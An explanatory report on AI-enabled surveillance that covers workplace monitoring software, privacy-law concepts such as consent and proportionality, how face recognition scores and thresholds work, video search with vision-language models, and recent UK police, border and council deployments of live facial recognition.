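# AI-enabled surveillance at work and in public: how it works, what it does, and how it is regulated

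## What does AI add to cameras and work records?

AI-enabled surveillance is the use of software to analyse recordings of people, such as the video from a street camera, the sound from a call-centre headset or the activity log of a work computer. Governments, shops, employers and private individuals all do this. People were recorded before AI, but AI has made it affordable to examine more of the recordings.

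*The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019) describes a 1980s convenience store camera as a big, expensive device above the door, wired through the wall to a video recorder in a back room. Nobody watched the tape unless something dramatic happened. Cameras then became cheaper and more common. An industry study that Stanley cites counted about 40 million in the United States in 2014, or one for every 8.1 people. But watching the footage remained expensive, and Justice Department experts warned that after 20 minutes in front of a monitor, most people's attention has sunk "well below acceptable levels". Most footage therefore went unseen, which left the people in it some privacy. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaigning group, and wants tight limits on the technology, but his argument about the difficulty of watching footage doesn't depend on that position.

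Video analytics is software that detects, tracks, classifies or identifies people and objects in camera footage. With it, a shop owner can search a month of video for a man in a red cap, or get an alert whenever someone lingers near the till.

Networked office computers also keep records of log-ons, files and websites, but a manager who wanted to know how one employee spent a day used to have to find and interpret them by hand. Monitoring software collects keystrokes, browsing and screenshots from every laptop in the company and turns them into a score or an alert.

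### Four functions

A surveillance system can record people, identify them, infer something about them, or decide what happens to them. Each of these raises its own privacy question, so arguments that treat surveillance as one thing go wrong.

| Function | The shop camera | The office laptop | The privacy question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording | Stores video of everyone who comes in | Logs keystrokes, websites and screenshots | Should this record exist, and who can get at it? |
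| Identifying | Compares a customer's face with stored faces | Ties the activity to a named employee | Can people go about their business unrecognised? |
| Inferring | Labels someone as loitering or angry | Rates someone as productive or idle | Is the inference true, and is it anyone's business? |
| Deciding | Sends a guard, or bars the customer | Cuts a bonus, or starts a dismissal | Who answers for a mistake, and can the person contest it? |

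A system can do one of these without the others. For example, a counter over a shop door that records 340 visitors a day identifies nobody. A system can also identify people without knowing their names. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example of a shopping mall whose cameras recognise returning visitors to show them tailored advertisements. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) treats this as identification because the system singles out one individual from the rest, even if the mall never learns that person's name.

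Inference can fail even when the recording is perfect and the identity certain. Researchers and advocates told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, that productivity software often misses reading, thinking and helping a colleague, so that a worker who does a lot of these looks idle. The GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, from September 2025, also has a good example of a decision going wrong. A hotel housekeeper cannot finish a room because there are no towels. A supervisor on the spot would hear the reason; software registers an unfinished room, and she may get a reprimand. (The GAO interviewed 11 organisations, so its examples show how such errors arise and leave open how common they are.)

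AI adds most to identifying, inferring and deciding. It also changes recording indirectly, because easier analysis makes more footage worth keeping.

### From the stopwatch to the search box

Employers wanted this sort of detail long before they had computers. Frederick Taylor, the American founder of "scientific management", began studying factory work in the 1880s. From the 1910s, companies adopted his method of breaking each job into small tasks, timing them, and having managers decide how workers should perform them. According to *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the measurements extended to hand and eye movements and the effect of rest periods on output. Offices copied the factories, and in the early 1900s some typewriters had devices that counted keystrokes.

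These methods had limited reach. Marx and Sherizen (1986), in *Monitoring On The Job*, pointed out that a supervisor could not be everywhere, and that workers usually knew when he was around. The effort of watching people had limited surveillance without any need for legislation, but cameras and computers were removing that limit. Marx and Sherizen also saw a benefit in this, since human supervisors had sometimes been highhanded or discriminatory and a machine would not favour some workers over others.

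Closed-circuit television, in which cameras feed private screens or recorders, met resistance early. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work*, a review for Ontario's privacy commissioner (Molnar, 2025), describes a 1978 walkout at a Toronto textile factory. More than 200 workers, most of them immigrant women, walked out after management installed nine security cameras, one of them outside the women's washroom.

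Automatic monitoring came early to telephone work. Supervisors silently listened in on calls while computers logged how long each call took and what the employee did during it. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that by 1987 employers were using computer statistics to help evaluate around 6 million American office workers. Marx and Sherizen quote a Bank of America vice-president who said "I measure everything that moves" and judged his credit-card staff on 200 criteria.

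The Office of Technology Assessment used "electronic monitoring" for systems that automatically record statistics about people working on computers or telephones. The term has since widened to mean an employer's collection of data on workers through software, cameras, sensors or devices. Critics call the software "bossware".

Remote work brought monitoring into the home. Global demand for monitoring software in April 2020 was 108 per cent above its 2019 level, according to figures Molnar gathered, and the research firm Gartner found that the share of large US employers using it roughly doubled after the pandemic began, to 60 per cent. Its spread is harder to measure than these figures suggest. In one Canadian survey, about 52 per cent of businesses reported using the software, but in another, only 35 per cent of employees thought their company did. Molnar suspects that many employees do not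 know their company uses it. That may be right, but the business survey also targeted sectors suited to remote work, which would raise its figure.

Employers can use software to act on the data they collect about workers. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a report by the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, defines algorithmic management as the use of software, which may include AI, to automate all or part of what human managers traditionally did. The report groups the tools by whether they instruct workers (by assigning shifts, for example), monitor them (work speed, the tone of a call) or evaluate them (targets, leaderboards, sanctions). Many of these tools don't need AI. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, 90 per cent of the American managers said their firms used at least one such tool, partly because the category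 includes programs that only allocate work schedules. Across all six countries, 28 per cent of managers who use the tools said it was unclear who is accountable when the software gets a decision wrong.

The latest change came from the technology behind chatbots. Older video analytics had to learn each kind of object from many example pictures, and could find only those kinds. A vision-language model takes both images and ordinary sentences as input, and draws on general knowledge from its training text. Stanley explained in March 2025 that such a model might find a zebra in a video without ever having processed a photograph of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. A user can type "find me a male wearing a purple shirt and carrying a violin case" and search a whole video archive. Stanley put the price at roughly 10 cents per hour of video, so analysing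 the shop camera's footage day and night would cost about $2.40 a day.

He also warned in early 2025 that these models miscounted, misjudged the relative positions of objects, and made things up. That is a long time ago for this kind of software, and the models' price matters more to the argument than their error rate at the time. Screenshots are images too, so the same models can describe what is on a laptop's screen. AI can also monitor speech. In 2026 Burger King announced an AI chatbot for staff headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, as Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports.

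### The vocabulary of privacy law

Privacy rules differ by country, but they draw on a common stock of ideas.

Personal data is information about someone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A shop's video qualifies if the faces are clear enough. A dummy camera collects no personal data. Biometric data comes from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice, and can identify them. Legal definitions vary. Under the European Data Protection Board's reading of EU law, ordinary footage of a face becomes biometric data only when software measures the face to establish whose it is. The same footage can then get stronger legal protection.

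Notice means telling people about the monitoring. For the laptop, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects employers to define the purpose of monitoring clearly and to explain its nature, its extent and the reasons for it in terms that workers can easily understand (ICO, 2023). For the camera, notice usually means a sign. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that a sign only informs people, so a shopkeeper cannot put one up at the entrance and then argue that customers should have expected surveillance.

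The European Data Protection Board remarked in 2020 that a guard constantly watching a live screen may intrude more than a sealed recording that is opened only if there is an incident and is later deleted. That comparison is weaker when software can easily search the sealed recording too. A short retention period then protects people better than sealing the recording, because nobody can search deleted footage.

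Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Molnar notes that shops install cameras against theft and then use them to discipline staff. Stanley (2025), in *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, argues that mass surveillance always expands beyond its first justification. That is a strong claim, but he supports it with a real example. Flock runs a network of cameras that read car licence plates, and Stanley writes that US immigration enforcement is using the data. AI makes secondary use easier because people can use it to search old recordings for things nobody had in mind when the camera was installed.

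Proportionality is the legal test of whether an intrusion is suited to its aim, necessary for it, and not excessive. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* gives an example that matches the laptop case. An employer discovers that a few remote workers started later than they had recorded on their timesheets, and responds by giving senior managers automatic webcam images of staff. The ICO thinks this probably breaks the law because the employer could have checked log-on times and asked the workers to explain any gaps. Similarly, the shop owner would need to consider whether better locks or lighting would be enough without a camera. Some uses fail the test however useful they are. For example, the EDPB rules out cameras in a restaurant's toilets to check that they are tidy.

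### Why consent does so little

Surveillance rarely allows for valid consent, which under European and British law must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People's agreement to be monitored therefore usually doesn't settle whether the monitoring wrongs them.

A street camera films an unknown number of strangers at once. The operator cannot show that each of them consented beforehand, and if one of them later withdrew consent, it would struggle to prove that it had stopped processing that person's data. The EDPB does not accept that entering an area marked by a sign amounts to consent, and for many people the alternative would be to stay off the street.

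An employer knows who its workers are and can collect a signature from each of them, but their consent may not be freely given. Someone who depends on the employer for a wage may feel unable to refuse, which is why both the EDPB and the ICO tell employers not to rely on consent in most cases. Molnar describes delivery drivers for Amazon's contractors who must accept "biometric consent" terms, which cover constant AI-enhanced camera monitoring, as a condition of the job.

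Even workers who agree to be monitored may not know what they have agreed to. Someone who accepts a log of their working hours has hardly agreed to have their mental state or reliability predicted. Adem, Mitchell and Pontious observe in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* that software can make such predictions by combining data on behaviour, biometrics and location over time.

Consent is a valid legal ground when people can refuse without being disadvantaged. For example, the ICO accepts it when an employer lets staff sign in to devices with biometric data, as long as those who decline can use a PIN and are not disadvantaged. Otherwise, the operator needs another legal ground, and the question becomes whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

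### Who watches whom

How much surveillance affects a person depends a good deal on who holds the data. The state can stop, question and arrest the people it watches, and they cannot choose a different police force. A shop has less power over its customers, who can go elsewhere unless the other shops install the same system. ACLU staff point to cashier-less stores, which use AI-enabled cameras to track what customers take off the shelf and charge them for it.

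An employer watches the same people for hours every day and controls their income. If they work from home, its monitoring may also capture their families. Surveillance of workers and surveillance of the public also overlap. A camera over the till films both the cashier and the customer, and the owner may give the footage to the police.

Individuals also watch each other with doorbell cameras and phones. European data protection law does not cover much of this, because it exempts purely personal or household activity, such as showing holiday videos to friends. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that a home security camera that constantly records even part of a public space falls outside the exemption, so its owner must comply with the law.

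## How does software turn video into an identification or an alert?

A camera produces a series of still images, or frames, each made up of a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. Face recognition software reduces that grid to a single number that measures how alike two faces are, discarding most of the detail in the image. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) describes a current system that takes in about 2 million pixel values and produces one score. Da Hora thinks this reduction is itself a harm and wants to abolish facial recognition, but engineers who build the systems describe much the same steps.

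### From a face to a score

The software first finds the faces with a detector, a neural network that has learned from labelled photographs what faces look like. The detector puts a box around each face and marks five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates and scales the face until the landmarks sit in standard positions on a small square image, usually 112 pixels on each side. Without this alignment, a tilted head could produce quite different numbers from an upright one. *CipherFace* (2025), a paper on encrypted face search, cites research in which detection contributed up to 42 per cent to overall performance and alignment another 6 per cent. A face that the detector misses never reaches the later stages, which helps explain the first figure.

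A second network converts the aligned face into a face template, a list of numbers that represents the face. Software compares two faces by measuring how close their templates are. No single number represents a simple feature such as the length of a nose. Templates often have 512 numbers and take up about 2 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

The network has to learn to put photographs of the same person close together. Developers train it on large collections that contain several pictures of each person. FaceNet, a Google system from 2015, learned from three photographs at a time: two of one person (A and P) and one of somebody else (N). Training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

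loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

Here d is the distance between two templates (FaceNet squares it) and m is a safety margin. If the margin is 0.2 and the two pictures of the same person are 0.5 apart, a stranger 0.6 away gives a loss of 0.1, and training adjusts the network slightly to pull the pair together and push the stranger out. If the stranger is 0.9 away, the loss is zero and the network is not adjusted. After a very large number of adjustments, the network can also separate people who were not in the training photographs, which makes it useful to a shop or a police force. ArcFace, a later method that many current systems use, treats templates as directions from the centre of a sphere and requires a minimum angle between different people.

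The usual way to compare two templates x and y is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the two templates number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides that sum by the templates' lengths. For example, the two-number templates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give a top line of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Both have length 1, so the score is also 0.96. For (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the score is 0.6. The calculation is the same for real templates, but with hundreds of multiplications instead of two.

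The software then applies a match threshold, the similarity score above which it reports a possible match. A threshold of 0.9 accepts the first pair and rejects the second. Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), when a face passes the threshold, an operator or officer sees the camera image next to the stored one, decides whether anyone should approach the person, and records that decision. A shop's system can similarly send a guard the camera image and the stored one.

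### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a wanted man walks past a camera three times and scores 0.92, 0.71 and, with his head down, 0.55 against his picture. Three strangers also walk past, and their highest scores against the same picture are 0.64, 0.52 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.9, the system flags him once and flags no strangers. At 0.6 it flags him twice but also produces one false alert, which is an alert that misidentifies someone. At 0.5 it flags him all three times, along with two of the strangers. No threshold avoids every error, because his lowest score is below the highest stranger's score. A better camera or network can separate his scores from the strangers', but moving the threshold only changes how many errors are missed matches and how many are false alerts.

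The right match threshold depends on what happens after an alert. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people at mass gatherings, uses a threshold of 0.72. In a test on 200 pairs of images, 93 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 81 per cent of the true matches. Someone looking for a lost child might accept more wasted trips in exchange for a lower threshold that misses fewer matches, but someone about to detain a suspect should want a higher one.

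Thresholds from different systems are not comparable. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a city camera system, uses a threshold of 0.35, while POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some live police systems use 0.6. The higher number does not make the police systems stricter, because each network spreads its scores differently. Templates also work only with the software that produced them, so a police force that changes its software has to compute new ones from the original photographs.

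A second threshold may have no effect. The access-control system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) labels a face "Unknown" unless its distance from a stored template is below 1.0 and its cosine similarity is above 0.4. But for templates of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2S, where S is the cosine similarity. Any distance below 1.0 therefore already means a similarity above 0.5, so the second test never rejects a face that passes the first.

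The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easy they are to notice. A false alert usually comes to light when an officer checks it, but a missed match leaves no trace. British Transport Police therefore put volunteers from their own staff on a test watchlist, have them walk past the camera, and count how many the system catches. They expect false alerts on no more than one in 1,000 of the people scanned in most deployments. (Measured error rates, including differences between demographic groups, come later in the report.)

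### What makes matching worse

Face recognition works best on images like passport photographs, in which the face is straight on, evenly lit and sharp. A camera high on a pole captures the tops of heads, and strong sunlight puts half a face in shadow. British Transport Police say that software typically needs 20 to 100 pixels between the eyes, depending on the product, and that an ordinary 2-megapixel camera can cover at most three or four people side by side. Such a camera's picture is about 1,900 pixels wide and human eyes are roughly 6 centimetres apart, so at 60 pixels between the eyes, the middle of that range, the picture covers a strip less than 2 metres wide. A camera may therefore show a whole station concourse but provide enough detail for the software to recognise faces in only a small part of it.

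Crowds cause two problems. People block each other's faces, and a computer with too many faces to process may skip frames to catch up and miss someone on the watchlist. Funnelling people past the camera helps until they bunch up.

A match depends as much on the stored photograph as on the live image. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance warns that a face may have changed or aged significantly since the picture was taken. Old photographs can still work, however. Police Professional's *Twenty years on the run. Five seconds on camera* (2026) describes the arrest of a woman in London from an image taken two decades earlier, when she was a teenager. The case shows what a good system can do, but not how often old photographs fail, because missed matches go unreported.

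All else being equal, larger databases produce more false matches. Suppose that, at some threshold, one in a million comparisons between different people produces a false match. A passer-by compared with a watchlist of 1,000 then has about a one in 1,000 chance of setting off a false alert, rising to about one in 100 with a watchlist of 10,000. A search of 16.5 million photographs would return 16 or 17 wrong candidates on average. This is why police try to keep watchlists short, and why a match from a huge database deserves more suspicion than a match with the same score from a small one.

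### Live, retrospective and officer-initiated searches

Police use the same matching process in three ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, the set of face images that the system looks for. Retrospective facial recognition compares a face from a stored image or recording with a database after the event. In officer-initiated recognition, which British police call "operator-initiated", an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches for a match on the spot. British forces publish unusually detailed rules for all three.

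| | Live | Retrospective | Officer-initiated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose face goes in | Everyone who passes the camera | Someone in footage of a past event | One person in front of the officer |
| What the software searches | A watchlist, typically several hundred to a few thousand entries | Custody photographs; the Police National Database has over 16.5 million facial records | A database that the officer selects |
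| What police keep | No template of people who don't match; watchlist and alert data for up to 24 hours, video for up to 31 days (British Transport Police) | The image, for a time that depends on the offence, but not its template | Not the photograph |

The retention periods vary and have exceptions, for example when police need the data as evidence. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* guidance lets forces keep false alerts for up to 31 days, much longer than British Transport Police's limit for biometric data.

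Live recognition scans more people than retrospective recognition but keeps less about most of them. For retrospective searches, South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Policy on law enforcement processing under Part 3 Data Protection Act 2018* provides for the immediate deletion of the template made from the crime-scene image. But the forces also make templates of their custody photographs when they load them into the system, and they run later searches against that collection. The people in it have been arrested but not necessarily convicted. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office factsheet, reports more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the national database alone.

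*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes verification, which accepts or rejects a single pair of images, from identification, which ranks a whole database by similarity. A ranking always puts someone first, even if the person in the footage isn't in the database. South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Policy document for the overt use of Operator Initiated Facial Recognition (OIFR)* (2024) addresses this by combining the two. The app shows the officer up to six candidates who score above 0.66, or no results if nobody does. Before using the app, the officer must have made reasonable attempts to identify the person by less intrusive means.

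A search that finds no match doesn't prove much either. When the Metropolitan Police launched their new retrospective system, it could search only some of their custody photographs, so a suspect could be in police files without appearing in the results.

### Analytics that need no face

Much video analytics works without analyzing faces. An object detector draws boxes around people, cars and bags in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next by their position and appearance. From these tracks, the software can count people, detect when someone crosses a line, or measure how long someone has stood in a doorway. It may issue a loitering alert simply because a box has stayed in one area for three minutes, and it cannot determine whether the person is planning a burglary or waiting for a bus.

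Fall-detection software can estimate where the head, hips and knees are, and detect a fall when the body drops quickly and then stays horizontal. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office gives a similar example, in which software monitors a known suicide spot and alerts a police station when someone repeatedly paces there. Weapon detection is ordinary object detection trained on pictures of guns and knives. A knife in a hand is hard to identify because it may cover only a few pixels and look much like a phone.

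"Aggression" is harder to detect because it isn't an object or a posture. Developers usually collect clips, have people label some of them as aggressive, and train a network to reproduce the labels. The network learns what the labellers thought aggression looked like, so it may flag friends who are play-fighting. Sellers still offer aggression detection. According to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026), the cameras that British councils are installing are advertised as able to detect weapons, "aggressive behaviour" and trespass, and the buyer chooses which functions to switch on. Software marketed as able to read emotions raises further problems, which the section on workplaces covers.

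Number-plate readers turn a picture into text. Many have an infrared lamp, because plates reflect light straight back towards its source and so stand out in the dark. The software finds the plate, straightens its image, reads the characters, and stores them with the time and place. It can then check the plate against a list of wanted vehicles. Since a plate is a short piece of text, the comparison can be exact, with no similarity score. Mistakes come from misread characters, such as an 8 for a B, and from criminals who copy another car's plate. Text takes little space to store and is quick to search, so a network of readers can reconstruct where a car has been, though not who was driving, for as far back as its records go.

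Clothing can serve as a rough substitute for a face. The Home Office describes police searching hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a jacket of a certain colour and style to reconstruct a suspect's route. This method fails if the suspect takes the jacket off, and it also picks out other people wearing similar jackets. Like face recognition, gait recognition uses a network to create a template, but from a sequence of body outlines or joint positions as a person walks. It can work at distances where a face is a blur, though a heavy bag or an injury may change the result.

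Oswald, McCartney and colleagues report in *Government consultation on a new legal framework* that British police forces are already exploring tools that filter footage by clothing and objects. They want the law to cover such tools because a person's belongings are often a proxy for their identity. That seems right, since a system that follows one red coat across twenty cameras has singled out its wearer even if it doesn't analyse her face. In interviews with officers, they also found a worrying openness to "snake oil", with sellers repackaging basic tools as bespoke AI and not disclosing how they work.

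### Searching footage in plain language

A vision-language model lets the user choose what to look for. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes one frame per second from a recording and asks the model a question such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" If the answer is yes and the model's internal confidence is high enough, the system saves the frame and its time for a human to check.

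They tried four models on 950 videos of 13 kinds of crime and accident, then checked 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by hand. Only 2,342 of those frames visibly showed the activity in question, although every one came from a video with that label. This is how often the models answered yes:

| Model | When the activity was visible | When it was not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
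| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

Choosing a model involves the same trade-off as setting a threshold. InstructBLIP finds nearly all the relevant frames, but only because it answers yes to almost every frame. Qwen2.5-VL misses three out of four relevant frames, but it has 60 chances to catch an incident that lasts a minute. It flagged at least one frame in 67 per cent of the crime videos, though some of those flags will have been wrong. When the researchers searched 50 ordinary videos for all 13 categories, Qwen2.5-VL raised a flag in under 2 per cent of searches, compared with 62 per cent for InstructBLIP.

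The wording of the question also affects the results. Changing it to whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime led LLaVA-1.5 to answer "uncertain" for 80 per cent of the frames. Cavasin and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-VL cuts review time by more than 85 per cent, but that figure compares processing time with the length of the video. It leaves out the time a person needs to check the flagged frames, so the real saving is probably smaller. All four models are small and date from 2023 to early 2025, and current ones may do a lot better.

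Looking at single frames also loses the order of events. *ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed at the chipmaker Qualcomm that keeps more of that order. A tracker first cuts the recording into short clips of individual people. A network then turns each clip and the user's query into lists of numbers. The query can be a sentence alone or a sentence with a photograph ("When did this person enter the building?"). The system picks the three clips whose numbers are closest to the query's and sends them to a video model, which writes an answer that includes a time. Answering a query takes 2.6 seconds on average once the clips are in the database.

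The system answered 66 per cent of 1,041 multiple-choice questions correctly, but it was much worse at identifying when events happened. On average, the predicted and true intervals shared only 13.6 per cent of the total time they covered. For two ten-second intervals, that would be an overlap of about 2.4 seconds. The test recordings were also short, averaging six minutes, whereas an investigator may have days of footage from dozens of cameras.

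An investigator can work with an approximate time by watching the minutes around it, but an invented event is more dangerous. In one example, Park and colleagues asked about an event that never occurred. Their system found no evidence of it, but the video model without the retrieval step still gave a start and end time.

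## Who uses AI cameras in public places, and for what?

In Britain, police forces, immigration officers, councils and shops compare the faces of passers-by with lists of people they want to find. In the United States, the main dispute is about cameras that read number plates, though immigration agents also use their phones to match faces. The operators look for different people, and some reveal far more than others about what they do.

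### Vans and lamp posts in London

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists nearly 300 deployments of live facial recognition in London between 6 January and 16 October. The estimates for each deployment add up to about 4.6 million faces, though people who walked past on several days were counted more than once. Officers usually set up on a shopping street or outside a station for about five hours. The stated reason for all but 15 deployments is "crime hotspot". The exceptions include football matches and the weekend of the Notting Hill Carnival, when police scanned about 293,000 faces in two days. Police policy also allows deployments to look for missing people, but the 2026 record lists none.

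The watchlist grew from about 16,800 entries in January to about 18,500 in October, far more than the few hundred to few thousand typical of live systems in Britain. The Metropolitan Police calls its watchlists "bespoke" and compiles each one no more than 24 hours before a deployment. Yet on 8 January officers used 16,846 entries in Harlesden and 16,844 in Hammersmith, and lists from the same day are usually about this close in length. Officers therefore seem to search for mostly the same people wherever they deploy, and a list for the whole city is hard to describe as tailored to one high street. There is a reasonable case for using one, since wanted people travel. In *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, from June 2026, the force reports that 61 per cent of the offences behind its arrests in Croydon, south London, happened in the borough, so 39 per cent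 happened elsewhere.

The list also includes people who are not on the run, so police can use the system to check whether someone is obeying a court order as well as to catch fugitives. In February 2026 the Croydon system flagged a registered sex offender. The officers who stopped him found that he was messaging a child, in breach of a court order, and he went to prison.

Live facial recognition in London used to need a van to carry the cameras and computers. In October 2025 the police began a trial with cameras on lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street. Specialist officers watch the feeds remotely, while colleagues on the street respond to alerts. More than 470,000 people walked past during 24 operations in six months. Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* calls this a move to "semi-permanent fixed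 infrastructure". Police switch the cameras on only when officers are present, but the cameras stay in place between operations, so only the force's own policy and staffing limit their hours.

In January 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* said there were "currently no plans to extend the pilot to other areas". By June the force had promised fixed cameras in the West End and Soho before the end of the year, and a faster rollout across London from 2027. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) put the number of cameras for central London at "dozens". Big Brother Watch's *Fixed facial recognition cameras to be installed in West End* (2026) cites a report in The Guardian that six more areas would follow within a year. Croydon is also keeping its cameras, for what the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every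 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* calls "regular" deployments.

The force says it can move the new fixed cameras when crime patterns change. Permanent cameras were due on Oxford Street in December 2026, however, according to press reports collected in Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a daily digest of surveillance news. In early November the Home Office also announced live facial recognition and metal detectors for Westminster and Croydon as part of a campaign against knife crime (Crow's Nest, *UK police deployed live facial recognition*, 2026).

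### Other forces, and the railways

In early 2026, ten British police forces owned live facial recognition systems and used them regularly, according to Big Brother Watch's response to a government consultation. The group campaigns for a legal ban on the technology. Its response warned that police tend to keep these systems after piloting them, and police in Croydon have done so.

The UK government plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans fivefold. Nottinghamshire Police were among the next forces to adopt the technology, in the summer of 2026, and described it as "just another tool to fight crime". Collings (2026) reports in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt* that eight organisations wrote to the force to object, partly because the cameras scan everyone who walks past. The policing minister promised legislation in November (*Croydon MP promises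 new laws for Live Facial Recognition*, Inside Croydon, 2026), but police are introducing the vans and cameras before the new law is in place.

Officer-initiated facial recognition, which runs on phones, is spreading less predictably. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reported that West Yorkshire Police documents anticipated a launch in 2026, but the force said it had set no date. Thames Valley Police had not confirmed a start date either.

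British Transport Police, who cover the railways, began a trial of live facial recognition in February 2026. In August they extended it to the London Underground, starting at Victoria, and planned to rotate between stations until November. Their watchlist is narrower than the Metropolitan Police's and covers people sought for serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. The force's *LFR Policy* (2026) justifies the location by stating that those on the list have already offended on the rail network. The force initially left missing people off the list.

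Jaffer (2026) reported in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that the railway trial had produced no confirmed matches after six months. The force said it had set a high threshold to avoid misidentifying anyone. Officers at the deployments made 13 arrests by ordinary means. The high threshold and the short watchlist make matches unlikely. It is fair to ask whether scanning all those passengers is proportionate when it finds nobody, although trials are run partly to answer that question.

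### From the high street to the ferry port

Police bought live facial recognition to find criminal suspects. At Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Dublin, immigration officers now use it to find people who have returned to Britain after deportation. The Home Office has published documents that show this change step by step.

In October 2025 the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* described a "time-limited" proof of concept at a UK port, aimed at people returning in breach of a deportation order. South Wales and Greater Manchester police supplied the equipment, according to Greenberg's *Live Facial Recognition To Be Trialled At UK Border*. The Home Office chose Holyhead because its intelligence suggested that deported people were coming back through the Common Travel Area, The Irish Times reported in *Facial recognition technology to be trialled on passengers at Holyhead*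 (2026). This arrangement lets people travel between Ireland and the UK without routine immigration checks.

The first trial lasted three days in November and covered ten sailings. One camera compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 entries and raised no alerts, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. For the second trial, later that month, the watchlist grew to 4,867 entries. The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force* reports that this trial scanned 5,474 faces and resulted in two alerts and one arrest.

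The Home Office then rewrote the policy. The opening of its *Immigration Enforcement Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), published that February, no longer mentions a time limit. It refers to a "port or ports" and adds people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime as a second group of targets. The accompanying *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) also allow officers to list anyone sought on a charge for such a crime. A third trial at Holyhead was due to start on 23 February.

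Within about four months, a police tool had become a form of border control, and the time-limited trial was now a policy with more targets. Each step was small and easy to defend, since police already look for people wanted on warrants and nobody gets onto the Holyhead list merely for being foreign. But ferry passengers now go through an identity check on a route that normally has none. The limits could also change again, because the Home Office says its list of targets applies to "current" deployments. Ireland's government, by contrast, has promised that its police will use live recognition only in emergencies such as terrorism or missing-person cases.

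The procedures include safeguards. A police officer looks at each alert, an immigration officer must agree that the faces match, and a third person then approaches the passenger to establish who they are. Avoiding the camera is not enough reason to question someone. The rules on signs are less reassuring. The public must be able to tell that facial recognition is running, but the Home Office says "unduly extensive signage" may undermine an operation to find offenders.

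### Councils

In August 2026 Liberty Investigates revealed that two councils in the north of England were each running facial recognition on more than 100 cameras without having consulted the public first.

North Tyneside has 193 cameras that check faces against watchlists, and Northumbria Police ask the council to add people to those lists. Many of the cameras are in housing blocks, where they are meant to reduce antisocial behaviour. A council document also mentions looking for vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity". Tracking suspicious people is a much vaguer purpose than finding someone wanted for a crime. Residents who have to pass a camera to reach their front door cannot easily avoid it.

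Preston council has enabled facial recognition on 130 cameras but says it uses a watchlist on only one, to spot people it has banned from the town hall. That camera is in a council office where residents get help with welfare benefits and other problems. Unlike a banned shopper, who can usually go to another shop, a banned resident has no other Preston council to turn to. It is less clear why the function is enabled on the other 129 cameras. Without a watchlist, the software cannot alert staff to a particular person, but it could let them search recordings for a face later.

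It is hard to say how many other councils do this. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire told the website Comparitech that they used facial recognition, then told Liberty Investigates that they did not. They may have been genuinely confused, because some councils have bought cameras with the function but never switched it on. Harlow announced a camera network with facial recognition in June 2026. Hammersmith and Fulham, in west London, plans live cameras at ten busy places as part of a £3.2 million investment, but they were not yet running in August.

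Public bodies also differ in how much they disclose about what they keep and who sees it:

| Operator | What it keeps | Who sees the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metropolitan Police | Deletes the biometrics of people it doesn't want at once, and the watchlist after each deployment | Specialist officers, sometimes working remotely, and officers on the street |
| British Transport Police | Deletes faces without a match at once; keeps watchlist and alert data for up to 24 hours | An operator, then officers at the station |
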